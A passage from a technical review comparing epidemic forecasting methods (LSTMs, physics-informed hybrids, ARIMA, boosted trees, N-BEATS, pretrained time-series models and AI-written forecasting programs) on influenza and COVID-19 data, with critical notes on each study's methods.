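| Model | Simulated SIRS, changing rates | Simulated SIR, early outbreak | Influenza-like illness |
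|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.1310 | 0.1132 | 0.0224 |
| Neural ODE | 0.0497 | 0.0977 | 0.0299 |
| EINN with SIRS | 0.0247 | 0.0305 | 0.0302 |
| EINN with SEIRM | 0.1038 | 0.1400 | 0.0425 |
| EpiNode | 0.0195 | 0.0223 | 0.0093 |

The early-outbreak test shows that the right equations can help a model forecast from little data. When the models were given only the first tenth of the epidemic, EINN with SIRS had a 73% lower error than the LSTM. On real influenza data, though, the same hybrid's error was 35% higher than the LSTM's, and the SEIRM version's was 90% higher. Two of EINN's developers took part in this study, so a bias against it seems unlikely. However, the test gave every model only one series, and EINN is designed to use many.

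EpiNode's error on influenza was 58% below the LSTM's, and its predicted peak fell in the right week on average. But Su and colleagues tuned EpiNode's main settings for each dataset and left the other models at their defaults. The influenza result also comes from one region and one long forecast, covering the last 30% of the series. EpiNode did worse in two other regions, where the size of the peaks changed abruptly.

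Other experiments in the study help explain why hybrids fail. A physics-informed network forecast a simulated SIR epidemic accurately from the infected curve alone. When immunity waned, it still did well given data on every compartment, but with only the infected curve, it got the hidden compartments and the long-term forecast wrong. A model that learned the rates of an SIRS system worked on simulated data but missed the successive waves of real influenza. Several combinations of waning immunity, seasonal change and transmission can produce the same past curve but different future ones.

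### When the equations are wrong

Rama and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much unsuitable equations harm forecasts. They compared a physics-informed network with a compartmental model that uses the same SEIRD equations. They trained the network once, on simulated epidemics with a range of reproduction numbers and reporting delays, so that it could replace the solver. The table shows the WIS relative to persistence for forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

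| Data | Physics-informed network | Compartmental model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, $R_0 = 1.5$ | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Simulated, $R_0 = 2.0$ | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| COVID-19 deaths, London | 2.63 | 3.88 |

In the simulations, both models used the equations that generated the data, and both did far better than persistence. In London, each weekly fit used a single $R_0$, which could not follow the effect of the lockdown. During the growth phase and around the peak, both models predicted about twice the actual deaths one week ahead and four to seven times the actual deaths three or four weeks ahead. The network did better than the compartmental model, perhaps because it can depart a little from the equations, but its score was more than twice as bad as persistence's.

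Su and colleagues' two versions of EINN show the same effect without a lockdown. On simulated data with waning immunity, the version using the SEIRM equations, which leave out waning, had four times the error of the version using the SIRS equations.

A hybrid can also forecast well for a while with wrong equations, because $\beta$ compensates for the error. In the earlier example, 70% of a city's people are susceptible, but the model assumes 97% because some cases went unreported. If the true $\beta$ is 0.3, a $\beta$ of 0.216 gives about the same number of new infections, since 0.216 × 0.97 is about 0.3 × 0.7. Next week's forecast is fine, but with $\gamma = 0.1$, anyone who calculates $R_0$ from the model gets 2.2 instead of 3, and the model will overestimate how long the supply of susceptible people lasts.

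This weakens one of the main arguments for hybrids, which is that epidemiologists can read and check their parameters. In the simulated SIRS epidemic with changing rates, where the true values were known, EpiNode got the direction of change in $\beta$ right 67% of the time, and EINN 60%. For the recovery rate, both were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and for the rate of immunity loss, both were below 50%. Yet these two models had the most accurate forecasts on that dataset.

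Some mistakes are in parts of the equations that the network doesn't learn. Bousquet and colleagues add vaccination to their SIRD model with a term for people who become immune, but the printed equations subtract the wrong share from the susceptible compartment. With a 95% effective vaccine, vaccinating 100,000 people adds 95,000 to the recovered compartment but removes only 5,000 from the susceptible one, so the model's population grows by 90,000. If their program uses the same equations, its forecasts understate how much vaccination reduces infections. The LSTM predicts only $\beta$ and $\mu$, so at best it could offset the error by learning a $\beta$ that is too low.

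## Do simpler or newer methods forecast better than an LSTM?

Some simpler and newer methods do forecast better than an LSTM, but usually by small margins. ARIMA forecast daily cases more accurately than an LSTM in Malaysia, but less accurately in Thailand. Some newer networks have forecast US influenza slightly better than an LSTM, especially when first trained on other data. The top influenza entry of 2025–26 came from a system that uses AI to write forecasting programs.

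### ARIMA, boosted trees and analogues

A simple version of ARIMA predicts the next change in a series from the latest change and the latest forecast error:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = y_t + \phi\,(y_t - y_{t-1}) + \theta\,(y_t - \hat{y}_t)$$

Suppose weekly cases rose from 1,000 to 1,100, the forecast had been 1,080, and the fitted values are $\phi = 0.6$ and $\theta = 0.3$. The next forecast is 1,100 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 1,166. This version has only two numbers to estimate, so a few dozen weeks of data can be enough. But it applies the same rule in every phase of an epidemic, and with $\phi$ below 1 it always forecasts that a rise will level off. A version called ARIMAX adds covariates.

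A decision tree sorts past examples with yes-or-no questions, such as whether cases rose by more than 10% last week, and predicts the average outcome of the group that a new example falls into. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. Boosted trees train quickly and can use very different kinds of input. But like a standard LSTM, they cannot forecast far above the highest values in their training data unless the modeller has them predict growth instead of counts.

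The method of analogues searches an archive for past curves that resemble the last few weeks of the current one and averages what happened next. If the three closest matches, rescaled to the current level, continued to 260, 280 and 300 cases, the forecast is 280. The method needs an archive of similar waves, which a new disease lacks. A synthetic version fills the archive with simulated curves instead.

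### Simple models on case counts

*Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting* (Mahmud, 2025) compared ARIMA, an LSTM and a combination of the two on daily data from Malaysia. In the combination, ARIMA makes a forecast and the LSTM predicts ARIMA's error. The test data run from 11 August to 18 September 2021.

| Model | New cases: root mean squared error | New cases: MAPE | Deaths: MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
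| ARIMA | 1,603 | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| LSTM | 1,831 | 8.1% | 42.1% |
| Combination | 1,582 | 6.4% | 15.3% |

In these results, the LSTM forecast worse than ARIMA, although Mahmud concludes that it improved on ARIMA. One likely reason is the size of the network. A layer of 200 units has about 160,000 parameters, and the training period was only 180 days. When the two models were combined, the error for new cases was only 1% lower than with ARIMA alone, so the LSTM corrected little of ARIMA's error.

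The differences for new cases were not statistically significant, and the test covers only 39 days. ARIMA may also have had an advantage, because Mahmud seems to have chosen its settings using the same errors that appear in the results. In a separate forecast for 12 to 18 September, ARIMA did badly in the middle of the week, predicting 20,717 cases for 15 September, when Malaysia reported about 15,669. The LSTM predicted 19,182 and the combination 17,736.

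In the Thai comparison, the LSTM outperformed ARIMA at every horizon. Neither country's result is strong enough to establish which model is better for case counts in general.

The two-year study of Cyprus by Komodromos and colleagues helps show which simple model an LSTM should have to beat, although it did not include an LSTM. For forecasts up to seven days ahead, ARIMAX had an average error of 18.9% in one test period and 19.6% in another, compared with about 23% for boosted trees in both. For forecasts up to 21 days ahead, the better model depended on the phase of the epidemic. During the last wave, in summer 2022, boosted trees had an error of 27% and ARIMAX 44%. Outside that wave, boosted trees had an error of 47% and ARIMAX 29%.

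Komodromos and colleagues suggest that ARIMAX did worse in waves because it assumes that a series keeps the same statistical properties over time. Some of the difference could also come from the inputs. ARIMAX received only infection data and the day of the week, while the boosted trees also received hospital data, weather and an index of government restrictions. Leaving out the weather raised the trees' seven-day error from 25% to 34% in one of three test periods, but by less than one percentage point in the other two.

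### N-BEATS

N-BEATS is a neural network without recurrence, built as a chain of blocks made of ordinary layers. The first block takes the whole input window and produces a forecast and a partial reconstruction of the window. The network subtracts the reconstruction from the window and passes the remainder to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' forecasts.

Nazir and colleagues, who tested N-BEATS with and without mobility data, also report that it was far more accurate than an LSTM, but the errors they compare are not comparable, because the LSTM's almost certainly refer to cumulative totals and those of N-BEATS to daily cases. For the United States, they list root mean squared errors of 3.0 to 5.0 million cases for the LSTM, taken from an earlier study, and about 17,000 to 21,000 for N-BEATS without mobility data. An error of several million is implausible for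 daily cases in 2020, since the whole country had reported only 14.7 million cases in total by 5 December.

A second comparison uses cumulative totals for both N-BEATS and LSTM-Markov, an LSTM with a statistical correction to its output, on three dates in each of four countries. N-BEATS was closer to the reported total on 8 of the 12 dates when it did not use mobility data, and on 9 when it did. LSTM-Markov beat both versions of N-BEATS in Britain in January and February 2021. N-BEATS may well be the better model, but its lead is much smaller than the first comparison suggests, and the second comparison does not include a plain LSTM.

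### Networks that train on other data first

A time-series foundation model is a network that first learns from a large collection of time series, a stage called pretraining. A forecaster can then apply it to a new series as it is or continue training it on that series, which is called fine-tuning.

Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test on influenza in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*. They used about 20 years of weekly data on influenza-like illness from ten US regions and tested the models on later weeks from the same regions. The table shows the mean squared error for some of the models.

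| Model | Kind | 1 week | 4 weeks | Average, 1–4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFoundationCore | Mixture of pretrained forecasters | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |
| PatchTST, pretrained | Transformer, pretrained on influenza hospitalizations | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.412 |
| PatchTST | Transformer, no pretraining | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| LSTM, all weeks at once | Recurrent network | 0.145 | 0.735 | 0.449 |
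| LSTM, recursive | Recurrent network | 0.121 | 0.829 | 0.478 |
| Chronos-T5-base | Built like a language model | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| TimeLLM | Built on a language model | 0.394 | 1.050 | 0.724 |
| ARIMA | Statistical | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |

MultiFoundationCore runs several forecasting models and learns how to combine their outputs. Its mean squared error was 15% lower than the better LSTM's, so its typical error, measured by the square root, was about 8% lower. The best single pretrained network was about 4% ahead of the LSTM, and PatchTST without pretraining was only 1% ahead.

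The recursive LSTM was nearly as good as the mixture one week ahead, but it had a larger error than the other LSTM at four weeks. ARIMA matched the other LSTM one week ahead but then fell far behind, and at four weeks it was only slightly better than forecasting the historical average.

Jafari and colleagues developed MultiFoundationCore themselves. They scored only single-number forecasts, so the results do not show whether any model gives reliable ranges. However, they used the data as it stood on each forecast date, which avoids the problem of later revisions.

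### Why the language-model methods did worse

Chronos rounds each value in a series to one of a fixed set of symbols and predicts the next symbol, much as a language model predicts the next word. TimeLLM converts stretches of the series into a form an existing language model can process, then converts the model's output back into numbers. Jafari and colleagues argue that such conversions can lose details that matter in an epidemic, such as the size and slope of a wave.

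This explanation is more convincing for TimeLLM, which did worse than the LSTMs even after fine-tuning on influenza data. Chronos apparently had no fine-tuning, and it forecasts recursively, which is a disadvantage at longer horizons. Its one-week error of 0.151 was quite good for a network that had never trained on this series, and only slightly above the 0.145 of both ARIMA and the LSTM that predicts all weeks at once.

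TimeLLM and Chronos received only numbers in this test, so the result is not evidence against PandemicLLM, which uses a language model mainly to take in written information such as descriptions of new variants.

### What pretraining does about the data shortage

A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from the local series, including general patterns such as the persistence of a trend or the shape of a seasonal cycle. A pretrained network has already learned such patterns from other series, so it can use the few local waves to adjust them to the local epidemic.

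Pretraining on data unrelated to epidemics can also improve forecasts. Pretraining lowered PatchTST's average error from 0.439 to 0.412 with influenza hospitalizations, to 0.415 with a collection of about 100,000 series from many fields, and to 0.422 with road traffic. Road traffic data contain no information about influenza but still produced more than half the gain from hospitalizations. The gain from hospitalizations could be slightly inflated, because that series covers roughly the last three seasons and probably overlaps with the test period.

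Pretraining hardly changed PatchTST's accuracy one week ahead and helped most at three and four weeks. Another transformer, iTransformer, improved after pretraining on hospitalizations but got worse after pretraining on COVID-19 deaths, whose waves followed a different pattern.

Additional local data can help even more. In a separate six-month test, Jafari and colleagues used TFT, a network that contains an LSTM. Its average error was 0.583 with three years of influenza-like illness data and 0.428 with 20 years. Pretraining on hospitalizations as well reduced it to 0.346. Retraining PatchTST every ten weeks also reduced that model's error, to 0.422, the same as with road-traffic pretraining.

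Pretraining cannot supply facts that are missing from all the data, such as how fast a new variant will spread or when a government will impose a lockdown. It mainly reduces the number of local examples a network needs to learn ordinary epidemic curves.

### Forecasting programs written by AI

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that combines a language model with tree search. The language model writes a program, and ERA runs it on past data and scores it with a measure such as the WIS. ERA then selects a promising program and has the language model change it. Each new version becomes a branch of a tree, so the search can return to an earlier version if a series of changes doesn't improve the score. ERA can also use ideas from published research.

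Aygün and colleagues report that 14 of their models beat the official US ensemble at forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. Almost all of the 11% lead they published is due to corrected data. Picking the best of many programs by their scores on the same past weeks can also make the winner look better than it is.

Real-time forecasts avoid both problems. According to Bracher and Funk, a revised version of Google's system, called Google SAI Ensemble, led the real-time rankings for all three diseases it forecast in 2025–26. One of these was influenza, for which Shamsi reports that it placed first in the CDC's evaluation. The revised version combines several programs, whereas the original used only the best one it found.

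Bracher and Funk describe the winning entry only as an ensemble, so its programs could use neural networks, compartmental equations, statistical methods or a mixture. Its success is good evidence for combining automated search with an ensemble, but it doesn't show whether an LSTM is better or worse than the alternatives. Bracher and Funk also caution that relative performance can change markedly between seasons.

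### When an LSTM is still a reasonable choice

Newer and larger networks do not always forecast better when data are limited. Jafari and colleagues also forecast influenza hospitalizations, using only about three years of weekly data. Among models that used hospitalizations alone, the most accurate was TinyLSTM, an LSTM with only a few units. Its mean squared error was 20% lower than their ordinary LSTM's and 27% lower than PatchTST's. When the models also received data on influenza-like illness, only MultiFoundationCore did better than TinyLSTM, with an error about 5% lower.

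A small LSTM is therefore a reasonable choice for a series covering a few years, and a larger one for data covering many years or regions. For forecasts several weeks ahead, the LSTM should probably predict all the weeks at once. With only a few months of data from one place, ARIMA is a safer starting point. An LSTM is worth its extra complexity only if it beats both ARIMA and persistence.

LSTMs are also convenient when a forecaster has useful covariates, such as up-to-date variant shares, because each one can be added as another input. Chronos and TimeLLM in their standard form need extra components to use such data.

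PatchTST looks like a better choice than an LSTM for regions that supplied no training data. When Jafari and colleagues tested the models on such regions, the average error was 0.609 for the LSTM and 0.449 for PatchTST. However, the data covered only ten regions, so the networks had few examples of how epidemics differ from place to place.
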